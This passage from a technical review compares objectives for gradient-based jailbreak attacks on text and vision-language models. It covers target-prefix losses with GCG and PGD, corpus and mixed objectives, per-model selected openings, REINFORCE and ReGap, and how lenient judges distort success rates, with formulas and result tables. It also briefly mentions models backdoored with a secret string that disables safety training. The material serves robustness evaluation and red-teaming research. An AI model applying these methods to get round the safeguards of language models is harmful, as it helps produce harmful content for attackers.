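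If $\psi$ is 1 for every response that starts with the target phrase, harmful or not, the same formula gives the direction that lowers the target-prefix loss. For input A, nine in ten of the responses in that average are harmless. The ideal step would also make harmful continuations more likely after the target phrase, but the target-prefix step does this only by chance.

However, the ideal direction is hard to estimate. At the start of an attack on a well-trained model, almost every sampled response is a refusal, which leaves almost no other responses to average over. Attacks that use reward-based objectives, which score whole sampled responses, have to work around this problem.

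### What the model writes after the opening

Zhu and colleagues measured how often an affirmative opening leads a model to comply. They ran GCG with the usual affirmative targets on four text models and 50 highly harmful requests, and labelled 800 responses by hand. A response counted as a success only if it complied with the request and was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. By this standard, roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model.

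They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete responses and unfaithful responses. An incomplete response may repeat the request as a title and then stop. An unfaithful response looks compliant but doesn't really answer the request, as when the model treated a dangerous object as if it were a seed and gave advice on watering it. The table gives the shares that their automatic judge, a prompted Llama 3.1 model, assigned when GCG could optimise 20 tokens.

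| Model | Success (%) | Direct refusal (%) | Incomplete (%) | Unfaithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |

The attack succeeds almost equally often against Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but it fails for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refuses, which suggests that the optimiser often failed to make it produce the target prefix. Gemma 2 hardly ever refuses, but its answers are useless to the attacker.

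When Zhu and colleagues grouped the attacks by their final loss, direct refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and unfaithful responses took their place. Even at low loss more than 80% of attacks failed. To take the optimiser out of the picture, they then prefilled the opening, which means that they wrote the target phrase into the model's response themselves and let the model finish. This brings the target-prefix loss to zero. Refusals disappeared, and the success rate was still not much higher than under GCG. In the notation above, prefilling sets $a$ to 1, so the success rate that remains is $h$, and for these models $h$ was low. (The test does not cover inputs that change what follows the opening as well as the opening itself.)

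Letting the optimiser use 40 tokens instead of 20 doubled success on Llama 2 to 26.1%, but slightly reduced it on Gemma 2, to 9.5%. In another test, GCG wrote the entire 40-token prompt, so the request no longer had to appear in it. On Llama 3, this cut direct refusals from 37.3% to 16.2%, but success also fell, from 16.4% to 14.1%, because every refusal the attack avoided became an incomplete or unfaithful answer. The same change raised success from 16.5% to 47.0% on Llama 3.1 and from 26.1% to 42.1% on Llama 2. The objective can therefore work on some models, and the failure rate of one kind of attack is a poor predictor of another's.

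Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models either to avoid the well-known affirmative openings or to recover after writing them. They offer no direct evidence, but other researchers describe the same behaviour. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* that models with safety training often repeat the affirmative phrase and then refuse. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes responses that name a dangerous computer function and then implement it safely. An early sign of this came in 2023, when Vicuna swore and then wrote that it had been joking.

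A lenient judge can hide these failures. The usual test in the first GCG experiments, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces, counted a response as a success if it contained none of more than two dozen phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A response that began "Sure, here is", repeated the request and stopped would count as a success. The test could also miss real successes, such as a harmful answer that included the word "illegal".

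Language models make better judges than a list of phrases, but some of them also overcount successful attacks. On Gemma 2, hand labels gave an ASR of about 10%, while existing judges gave estimates as high as nearly 40%. The judges made no such errors on direct refusals, but they misjudged incomplete and unfaithful responses, which attacks that target the opening of a response tend to produce.

An evaluator who uses this objective can therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's robustness. With a lenient judge, Gemma 2 looks more vulnerable to this attack than it is. With a strict judge, it looks close to robust, even though the same optimiser succeeds far more often when the attacker chooses openings to suit the model and the request.

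### An opening the model would not choose

Direct refusals have a different cause. The standard target phrase is the same for every model, but models differ in how they usually begin a response. Llama 3 rarely starts with "Sure" and often starts with "Here". When Zhu and colleagues shortened "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets and reran GCG on Llama 3, the final losses were consistently lower and the success rates higher.

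Xiu and colleagues make the same point about fixed targets in general, which usually have very low probability under a safety-trained model. A first token with an initial probability of one in a million contributes 13.8 to the loss, whereas one with a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6. Much of the optimisation goes towards getting a particular choice of word, which doesn't matter to the attacker.

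These measurements come from text attacks. Altering an image gives an attacker finer control over the model's output, so an unnatural opening is probably less of an obstacle, at least under a generous perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues reached their targets on every VLM they tried when they put almost no limit on the change to the image. But a better optimiser doesn't fix what follows the opening, so incomplete and unfaithful answers may make up a larger share of the failures on images than on text. With a budget of only 4/255, an awkward phrase could again make an attack fail.

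The target-prefix objective is poorly suited to diffusion-based models because they refine the whole response at once. *GPO-V* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that these models can still turn a response into a refusal after its opening has appeared.

### Images with the lowest loss

For images, there is direct evidence that the attack with the lowest loss is not always the most effective. In *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2025), Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024) attacked MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-2 with a budget of 32/255. They saved images at many points of the search and compared how often each led to a harmful response. The most effective images had a loss somewhat above the minimum, and some with a lower loss failed altogether.

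Their targets were a mix of harmful statements and affirmative replies, not bare openings, so the finding suggests that the problem extends to other objectives that raise the likelihood of fixed texts.

Hao and colleagues explain it by the shape of the loss. The attacker optimises the image on one set of requests and target texts and then uses it with other requests, which shifts the loss function slightly. This shift can raise the loss a great deal if the image sits in a narrow valley, but raises it less if the image sits in a broad, flat region. The explanation is plausible, but their supporting experiment is hard to reconcile with it. They conclude that an attacker needs fewer images where the minimum is flat, yet by their own description, success stopped rising at about five images in the two categories with sharp minima and at about nine in the two with flat minima. The gap between likelihood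 and harm in inputs A and B could also produce the pattern, without any narrow valleys.

The paper's success rates, 77.75% on MiniGPT-4 and 82.80% on LLaVA-2, do not measure the effect of choosing a higher loss, because the attack also uses several images together and starts from pictures that match the subject of the request. The criterion for success was loose too. Plain requests without an image scored 32.71% and 39.83%, mainly because the models readily answered questions about law, money, health and government, which the benchmark counts as prohibited.

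Evaluators differ in which input they keep at the end of a search. Zhu and colleagues kept the prompt with the lowest loss in all their GCG runs. Bailey and colleagues tested their images on 25 separate requests, had a language model judge the responses, and kept the image with the highest success rate. They still used the affirmative phrases to compute the gradient.

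## How much the choice of target text changes the result

Some attacks raise the likelihood of a fixed text that the attacker chooses. Several studies have compared different texts while keeping the rest of the attack much the same. The choice changed the ASR by more than 50 percentage points in one study and by about four in another.

### One word or a full opening

Among image attacks, the choice of target text had the largest effect on Chameleon, a family of open models from Meta that turn both images and text into discrete tokens. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked the 7-billion-parameter version with 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They optimised a separate image for each request over 500 gradient steps, without limiting how much the image could change, and kept the image with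 the lowest loss. They used one judge model to identify unsafe responses and another to identify refusals. Without an attack, 2.5% of requests led to an unsafe response and the model refused 77.5%.

Chameleon's image tokeniser has no usable gradient, so the researchers tried two differentiable approximations of it, which gave two variants of the attack. The figures below come from the model with the approximation in place.

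| Target text | ASR, embedding variant (%) | ASR, one-hot variant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" alone | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| "Sure" and a restatement of the request | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, plus a term against refusal | 66.3 | 44.3 |

An evaluator who used only the first target would have reported that Chameleon resisted more than 80% of attacks. The choice of target affected the result more than the choice between image and text attacks. GCG, the text attack, had a 63.8% success rate with the same kind of full opening as its target, within eight points of the rate for image attacks.

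Zou and colleagues rejected "Sure" alone as a target because its probability, $a$, can be close to 1 while $h$, the probability of harm after it, stays low. The low success rates for "Sure" alone are consistent with this reasoning, but they don't show how many of the failed images made the model produce "Sure".

For the third row, the researchers added the probability of a refusal opening to the loss. For a single request the loss is then

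$$L(x) = p(\text{refusal opening} \mid x, P) - p(\text{affirmative opening} \mid x, P)$$

With the extra term, the embedding variant had three fewer successes out of 80, which could be chance. The one-hot variant had more than 20 fewer. Rando and colleagues offer no explanation. The extra term may mostly duplicate the other, since two openings compete for the same probability and raising one tends to lower the other. The extra term also falls when the model writes something irrelevant, so it may lead the search to images that prevent refusal without producing an answer.

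### Choosing the opening by what follows it

Even a full opening may suit one model and not another. Zhu and colleagues therefore select openings separately for each model and each request. They start with language models that lack safety training and let them answer the request, using the target model's own probabilities to steer the wording. They cut the answers off at various lengths to get candidate openings, add small variations, and discard duplicates and refusals. Each remaining candidate $y$ then gets a score, which one can write as

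$$\text{score}(y) = 20 \log \hat{h}(y) + \log p_0(y)$$

$\hat{h}(y)$ is the share of 25 sampled continuations that a judge counts as harmful when the target model's response is prefilled with $y$. $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the model would write $y$ before the attack has changed anything.

So $\hat{h}$ is an estimate of $h$, and $p_0$ is the starting value of $a$. With a weight of 1 instead of 20, the score would be the logarithm of their product, which is the estimated probability, before the attack, that the model produces that opening and then a harmful continuation. With a weight of 20, an opening that doubles the rate of harmful continuations scores higher even if it is a million times less likely at the start, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. This makes sense if the optimiser can raise $a$ greatly but has little control over $h$. Zhu and colleagues tuned the weight on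 separate data and note that a weaker optimiser may need a lower one.

The estimate of $h$ should use the optimised prompt, but that doesn't exist yet, so the researchers use a hand-written prompt instead. Across four models and 50 requests, the estimates still correlated with the success rates of the finished attacks.

A second version of the objective uses a set $S$ of four openings for each request:

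$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\log \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid P)$$

The sum is inside the logarithm, as in the ideal loss, so the attack can succeed with any of the four. If each has a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.22, whereas the loss for just one of them would be 1.61.

The table compares the standard "Sure, here is" openings with one opening selected for each request. GCG optimised 40 tokens, which were either added to the request or used as the entire prompt.

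| Model | Added tokens: standard (%) | Added tokens: selected (%) | Entire prompt: standard (%) | Entire prompt: selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1 | 38.6 | 42.1 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.4 | 69.7 | 14.1 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.5 | 51.0 | 7.4 | 51.2 |

Using four openings instead of one raised the attack success rate (ASR) with added tokens to 61.0% on Llama 3.1 and changed it by less than three points on the other models. AutoDAN, another text attack, also did better with selected openings on every model. Its ASR rose from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama 3, but only from 51.0% to 59.6% on Llama 3.1.

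On Gemma 2, one half of the score worsened while the other improved. When GCG was limited to 20 tokens, the selected openings increased direct refusals from 4% to 17%, presumably because these openings were harder to produce. But they also reduced unfaithful answers from 67.8% to 35.0%, and the ASR rose from 11.2% to 42.0%.

The same judge helped select the openings and scored the final responses, which could inflate the gains. Zhu and colleagues checked this by rescoring the entire-prompt attacks with three other judges. On Gemma 2, the gain was 45 to 55 points with those judges and 44 with the original, so it doesn't depend on that one judge. However, all four models take only text, and the low starting loss probably helps less on images.

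### Harmful sentences as the target

The 66 derogatory sentences that Qi and colleagues used as targets do not answer any request. For sentences $y_1, \dots, y_m$, their corpus objective is

$$L_{\text{corpus}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

Here the logarithm is inside the sum, so the attacker cannot neglect any one sentence. The loss also cannot reach zero. As long as no sentence is the beginning of another, their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the loss is lowest when each of the $m$ sentences has a probability of $1/m$. For the 66 sentences in the study, the lowest possible average is $\log 66 \approx 4.19$ per sentence. A loss of 5 per sentence would therefore be close to the best possible, though it would be poor for a single short opening.

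The idea comes from prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a task by optimising its input instead of its weights. Qi and colleagues treated the sentences as a few examples of how a jailbroken model writes, and expected the image to cause that behaviour in general. They ran 5,000 steps of PGD against MiniGPT-4, then paired the image with 40 harmful instructions and read ten responses to each.

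| Image | Identity attacks (%) | Disinformation (%) | Violence and crime (%) | Hostility to humanity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Altered, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Altered, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The 66 sentences contain only identity attacks and hostility to humanity, yet the image also made MiniGPT-4 produce more disinformation and violent content. The model's safeguards were already weak, though, since it complied with about half the requests in those two categories when given an ordinary picture of a panda.

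*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that teacher forcing makes the corpus objective too easy. After a sentence's first few words, every term in the loss is computed as if the model had already written something abusive, so most of the loss measures whether the model will continue. To test how much the earlier words matter, the researchers gave two VLMs an unaltered image and the start of a response. The models almost never continued harmfully from the starts with the lowest toxicity scores, but did so about 20% of the time from those with the highest.

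Their alternative keeps abusive words $t_k$ as targets but places harmless text $b_1, b_2, \dots$ before them:

$$L_{\text{B2T}}(x) = -\sum_{k} \log p(t_k \mid x, b_1, \dots, b_{k-1})$$

They used this loss in 10% or 20% of the optimisation steps and the corpus loss in the rest, with a perturbation budget of 32/255. They tested two VLMs built on Vicuna, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. Perspective and Detoxify detect abusive language, while Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o judge whether a response is unsafe.

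| Judge | InstructBLIP: ordinary / corpus / mixed (%) | LLaVA-1.5: ordinary / corpus / mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2 / 4.8 / 43.5 | 0.1 / 1.3 / 14.9 |
| Detoxify | 0.6 / 7.8 / 44.3 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 12.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.1 / 77.9 / 83.6 | 16.9 / 25.5 / 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 / 48.3 / 76.4 | 9.2 / 15.9 / 47.5 |

The mixed objective did best with every judge. By GPT-4o's verdicts, the corpus objective more than tripled the success rate on InstructBLIP, so Kim and colleagues' hypothesis that it cannot turn a refusal into a response is too strong. The classifiers for abusive language may also overstate the new loss's success, because its targets are abusive words and a burst of insults would count as a success. When the researchers increased the new loss's share of the steps, InstructBLIP's responses became more obscene and less fluent.

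### Harmful sentences first, then compliance

Attacks that target affirmative openings tend to fail by producing harmless responses, whereas corpus attacks tend to fail by producing harmful text that doesn't fulfil the request. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, give an example of each on MiniGPT-4. When the model was given an image optimised for affirmative openings and asked for a message encouraging self-harm, it wrote one urging the reader to seek help. When it was given an image optimised on the corpus and asked for a computer virus, it wrote a rant about humans spreading viruses.

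They therefore used both targets in turn. The first stage optimises an image on the same 66 sentences for 5,000 steps. The second starts from that image and adds a string of text $s$ to each of 66 training requests $g_i$. It then optimises image and string together for 2,000 steps to make the affirmative openings $t_i$ likely:

$$\min_{x,\, s}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x,\, g_i \oplus s)$$

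PGD updates the image, while GCG updates the text string. The researchers reviewed the responses manually and counted only harmful answers that were relevant and useful. The held-out column covers 100 AdvBench requests that were not used in the optimisation.

| Target text | What the attacker changes | ASR, training requests (%) | ASR, held-out requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | Nothing | – | 37 |
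| Corpus | Image | – | 64 |
| Affirmative openings | Image | 89.4 | 83 |
| Corpus, then openings | Image | 92.4 | 89 |
| Affirmative openings | Image and text | 95.5 | 92 |
| Corpus, then openings | Image and text | 100 | 96 |

When the attacker could change both image and text, adding the corpus stage raised success from 95.5% to 100% on the training requests and from 92% to 96% on the held-out ones. These gains of three requests out of 66 and four out of 100 could easily be chance. That first stage also adds thousands of steps, so some of the gain may come from the longer search. The 19-point gap between the corpus and the affirmative openings when the attacker could change only the image is much less likely to be chance.

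### Why the effect varies so much

The studies make different comparisons. The study on Chameleon compared a full opening with a single word, a target that Zou and colleagues had already rejected. Wang and colleagues started with full openings and tested whether an extra stage would improve on them.

The starting success rate also limits the possible improvement, since an attack that already succeeds 92% of the time can gain at most eight points. The corpus stage looks more like the change on Chameleon when both are measured by the share of failures removed. It removed half of the remaining failures (four of eight), and on Chameleon the full opening removed 63% and 67% of the failures left by "Sure" in the two variants.

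Kim and colleagues show the same limit within one study. They paired their images with text from GCG and switched the images from the corpus objective to the mixed one. Success on AdvBench rose from 37.1% to 61.5% on LLaVA-1.5, but on InstructBLIP, where it was already 81.9%, it rose to only 82.7%.

But a high starting rate does not always mean a small gain. When GCG generated the entire prompt, the standard openings had similar success rates on Llama 2 (42.1%) and Llama 3.1 (47.0%), yet the selected openings added 30.5 percentage points on Llama 2 and 11.9 on Llama 3.1.

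Safety training may account for some of the remaining variation. If developers have trained a model to resist or recover from "Sure, here is", as Zhu and colleagues suspect, a different opening should help the attacker more than it would on a model without that training. Llama 3 fits this explanation, but no one has tested it by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without those openings.

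More safety training does not necessarily make an attack's effect smaller. Qi and colleagues measured how often three VLMs produced toxic continuations of provocative text. The rate for MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna, rose from 34.8% with an ordinary image to 67.2% under attack. The rate for a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much more extensive safety training, rose from 9.2% to 52.3%. This was a larger increase, though the LLaVA model still produced toxic text less often than MiniGPT-4 under attack.

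The measured effect of changing the target can be large or small depending on the judge. On InstructBLIP, switching from the corpus to the mixed objective adds 38.7 points on AdvBench according to Perspective, but only 5.7 according to Llama Guard 3, which had already flagged 62.1% of the responses to an ordinary image and so left less room for an increase. On Llama 3, replacing the standard openings with the selected ones raises the score from 38.0% to 82.2% (44 points) under JailbreakBench's judge, and from 14.1% to 79.5% (65 points) under the stricter judge of Zhu and colleagues.

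Some judges hardly check whether a response is relevant to the request. *JPS* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) paired AdvBench requests with responses that did not match them. Llama Guard 3 still gave an ASR of 98%, and the HarmBench classifier gave 62%. Such judges would favour the corpus objective, because they would count harmful text as a success even when it does not answer the request.

The ranking of targets can also depend on the test requests. Wang and colleagues found affirmative openings well ahead of the corpus on AdvBench, but on the 40 instructions from Qi and colleagues, the corpus led in all four categories. Its lead was 1.3 points for violence and crime, the subject closest to AdvBench, and 53.3 points for hostility to humanity. The percentages in the latter category fit three instructions with five responses each, which would mean nine successes for the corpus and one for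 the affirmative openings. In a further test, the two toxicity classifiers produced opposite rankings from the same responses. The affirmative openings led by 72.0% to 67.2% under Perspective, while the corpus led by 62.0% to 56.3% under Detoxify.

### Newer attacks and newer models

Recent attacks often change the target text together with other parts of the method. Chen and colleagues argue that forcing a fixed opening can distract a model from the request. They still use a fixed opening as the target for the image, but they make it easier to reach by also telling the model in the prompt to begin with it. Separate instructions, which language models revise after reading the responses, steer the content. In effect, the image and the requested opening raise $a$, and the other instructions raise $h$. The resulting ASR measures their combined effect, so it can't show how much of the success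 comes from the target text.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested several open VLMs from 2025, including Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. They consider the likelihood of exact tokens too rigid a target and compare word vectors instead. If $w_v$ is the vector for token $v$ and $p_t(v)$ its probability at position $t$, the model's average prediction is

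$$\mu_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\, w_v$$

and the loss is the average over positions of $1 - \cos(\mu_t, e_t)$, where $e_t$ blends the vectors of the current and later words of the target. A synonym with a similar vector can therefore lower the loss almost as much as the target word itself.

Cui and colleagues report higher success rates than the attacks of Qi and Wang, but their method also rotates and rescales the image at random during the search, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and optimises the image with prompts that dictate the opening. Comparing whole attacks therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new loss. Repeating the Chameleon test on the same VLMs, with only the target text changed, would show whether a poor choice of words still leads to vulnerability being underestimated by as much as it was in 2024.

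## Objectives that score the whole response

An attacker can also do without a target text. During the search, the attacker samples complete responses from the model, has a judge score them, and changes the input so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Let $\psi(y)$ be the judge's score for a response $y$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The quantity to raise is the average score over everything the model might write:

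$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, P)}[\psi(y)] = \sum_y p(y \mid x, P)\,\psi(y)$$

If $\psi(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is harmful, then $V(x)$ is the probability that the model's response will be harmful, and the ideal loss is $-\log V(x)$.

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) optimized this quantity to attack text models. They estimate its gradient with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Williams published in 1992. Developers normally use REINFORCE to adjust a model's weights so that its outputs score higher, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

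### Deriving the gradient

REINFORCE needs neither the full sum, which is too long to compute, nor a gradient through the judge, which reads discrete tokens.

Changing the input changes how likely each response is but not the score of a given response, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_x V = \sum_y \psi(y)\, \nabla_x p(y \mid x, P)$$

Replacing $\nabla_x p$ with $p\,\nabla_x \log p$, as in the result by Xu and colleagues, turns the sum into an average over the model's own responses:

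$$\nabla_x V = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\psi(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x, P)\right]$$

The attacker can estimate an average by sampling responses. For each response, the attacker multiplies the judge's score, which is only a number, by the usual log-likelihood gradient, computed for that response instead of a target text.

The estimate is noisy. If two samples score 0.8 and 0.9, the attacker raises the likelihood of both almost equally, although only the difference between them shows which way to go. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the scores reduces the noise. The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves the average unchanged:

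$$\nabla_x V = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[(\psi(y) - b)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x, P)\right]$$

With $K$ samples, Geisler and colleagues use the mean score of the other samples as the baseline for each one:

$$\nabla_x V \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\psi(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\psi(y_j)\right]\nabla_x \log p(y_i \mid x, P)$$

Suppose the model writes these four responses to a harmful request.

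| Sampled response | Score | Mean score of the other three | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Begins "Sure, here is", repeats the request and stops | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Begins another way and answers in part | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Begins another way and answers in full | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The next step makes the full answer more likely and the first two responses less likely. The target-prefix objective would have made the second response's opening more likely. Each response's weight depends on the others in the batch. If the partial answer had been in a batch with three refusals, its weight would have been 0.3 instead of 0.

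### "Adaptive, distributional, and semantic"

Geisler and colleagues describe their objective as adaptive, distributional and semantic. By "adaptive" they mean that the attack works with the model's current responses, which differ between models and change during the search. (An "adaptive attack" more often means one designed with knowledge of a particular defence.) "Distributional" means that the objective accounts for all the responses the model might write and their probabilities. "Semantic" means that the score depends on what a response says, not on its exact wording.

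They also want the objective to be consistent, so that a better value always means a stronger attack. The target-prefix objective doesn't meet this requirement. In one of their examples, GCG made Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60% likely to begin with the target phrase, but the model then completed the response harmlessly.

Geisler and colleagues' own objective is consistent only with unlimited samples. With the formula above, four refusals all get weights of zero, and so do four fully harmful answers, so the loss is the same for a failed attack and a perfect one. To choose which prompt to keep at the end, they therefore add a large penalty to the loss whenever the model's greedy response, the one it writes by always taking the most likely token, is harmless.

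### When every sample is a refusal

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response at the start of an attack, four random samples will all be harmless 96% of the time. Every score is then about zero, so every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The attacker would need 69 samples for an even chance of seeing at least one harmful response.

Geisler and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They add a small constant to the baseline, which gives each of four refusals a weight of −0.025, so the attack at least moves away from them. They also choose most of the texts instead of sampling them at random. Each step uses up to four:

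- a seed, normally the standard affirmative opening, which the model extends to 128 tokens
- one random response
- the greedy response
- a harmful response from earlier in the search, once there has been one

The seed's opening always gets a score of at least 0.5, regardless of the judge's rating. The objective therefore still includes the fixed text, but the attack can move away from it. In one attack on Llama 3 8B, the random response was harmful at step 7 and the greedy response at step 17. The affirmative opening became more likely until then and less likely afterwards.

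Choosing the texts this way biases the estimate, because they no longer follow the model's own probabilities. The researchers accept the bias because the attack works better with it. The table shows the results on Llama 3 8B as they added texts to GCG's objective.

| Texts in the objective | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Affirmative opening | 35 |
| Opening and random response | 36 |
| Extended opening and random response | 34 |
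| The same, plus an earlier harmful response | 56 |
| The same, plus the greedy response | 73 |

Using the single random sample that the derivation calls for did not help. Most of the gain came from keeping a harmful response and tracking the most likely response.

### Results on text models

Geisler and colleagues put the new objective into two existing attacks, GCG and a version of PGD for text, and left each attack's other settings unchanged. The PGD version treats each token as an adjustable mixture of words, then converts the mixtures back into real tokens. The main experiments used five text models and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. HarmBench's judge, a version of Llama 2 13B, scored one greedy response per request.

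| Model | GCG: target prefix (%) | GCG: REINFORCE (%) | Text PGD: target prefix (%) | Text PGD: REINFORCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

An evaluator who ran GCG with the usual target would have concluded that Llama 3 resisted about two thirds of the attacks, but if the judge is right, it resisted at most about a quarter.

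But GCG with a better target text does nearly as well as REINFORCE on this model. Geisler and colleagues also ran GCG with openings they had selected for Llama 3 using Zhu and colleagues' method, and the ASR was 70%. This is three points below REINFORCE, a difference of six requests out of 200, which could be chance. Using a selected opening as the seed for REINFORCE raised the ASR to 81%, so combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The advantage of REINFORCE over selected openings was much larger on a version of Llama 3 with an added defence.

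The GCG results are also weak evidence about the REINFORCE gradient, because GCG uses the gradient only to propose candidate prompts (512 per step here). When the researchers proposed candidates at random and used REINFORCE only to pick among them, the attack still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Proposing candidates with the affirmative objective's gradient and picking with REINFORCE also worked well. Text PGD has no candidates to pick from and depends much more on the gradient, and REINFORCE improved it by only 5 and 12 points on the two Llama models.

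### What the samples cost

Sampling and judging responses slows down each attack step. In a timing test on Llama 3, a step of ordinary GCG took 1.3 seconds. With REINFORCE, a step took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful, of which 8.9 seconds went to scoring the 512 candidates on longer texts. On average, a step with REINFORCE took 9.4 times as long for GCG and 33.3 times as long for text PGD.

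Geisler and colleagues reply that total time matters more than time per step. They ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps instead of 500, and on Llama 3 the REINFORCE attacks were still more successful at most running times. However, they measured success in this comparison with the same judge that guided the REINFORCE attacks, and this choice favours REINFORCE.

### ReGap

In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for a better predictor of jailbreak success than the target loss. Their measure, ReGap, still uses a fixed harmful text but compares it with the harmless response the model would otherwise give. Unlike REINFORCE, it doesn't score whole sampled responses.

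ReGap starts from a standard description of safety training. The developer begins with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and trains a model $\pi$ to earn a high reward $r$ without straying too far from the reference. If $\beta$ sets the penalty for straying, the best possible model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is now the whole prompt and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

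$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So anyone with both models can work out which responses the training favoured. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when one subtracts two rewards. For a harmless response $y^+$ and a harmful one $y^-$, leaving out the constant $\beta$,

$$\text{ReGap} = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

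Suppose safety training makes a model 60 times as likely as the reference model to refuse a prompt and 200 times less likely to give a harmful answer. ReGap is then $\log 60 + \log 200 \approx 9.4$. If, with an adversarial string in the prompt, the trained model is only twice as likely as the reference model to refuse and 2.5 times as likely to give the harmful answer, ReGap falls to $\log 2 - \log 2.5 \approx -0.2$. The negative value means that, for this prompt, safety training has raised the probability of the harmful answer by a larger factor than that of the refusal.

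Xie and colleagues computed the target loss and ReGap for adversarial prompts against Vicuna 13B. Prompts with a high target loss usually failed, but a significant share of those with a loss below 0.3 also failed. Prompts with a negative ReGap almost always succeeded. The AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.82 for the target loss and 0.97 for ReGap. Guessing would give 0.5.

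The success criterion probably favoured ReGap. A response counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, and ReGap includes the likelihood of the model's usual harmless response, which for a harmful request is typically a refusal. The test therefore shows that ReGap predicts whether the model refuses, but not whether ReGap distinguishes a real answer from an incomplete or unfaithful one.

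The second test has a similar problem. It used five models in which other researchers had planted a secret string that switches off safety training. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts without the string and nearly 99% with it. But the harmful responses used to calculate ReGap came from the same models with the same string in the prompt, so their high likelihood under those conditions is hardly surprising.

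Xie and colleagues also trained a model to write adversarial strings that lower ReGap. A similar system, AdvPrompter, uses much the same optimisation, but its objective is the likelihood of a target text. With one attempt per held-out request, the ReGap model succeeded 48.1% of the time on Vicuna 13B, compared with 19.5% for AdvPrompter. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 4.8% and 1.0%.

Removing the reference model on Llama 2 left an objective that only raises the likelihood of the harmful response and lowers that of the harmless one. The success rate with ten attempts per request fell from 10.6% to zero. The researchers suggest that without the reference model, the search concentrates too much on making the harmless response unlikely. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so an attacker can keep improving the loss by making the harmless response less likely, without making a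 harmful one any more likely. This could also explain why adding a term against refusal lowered the success rate of one attack on Chameleon.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

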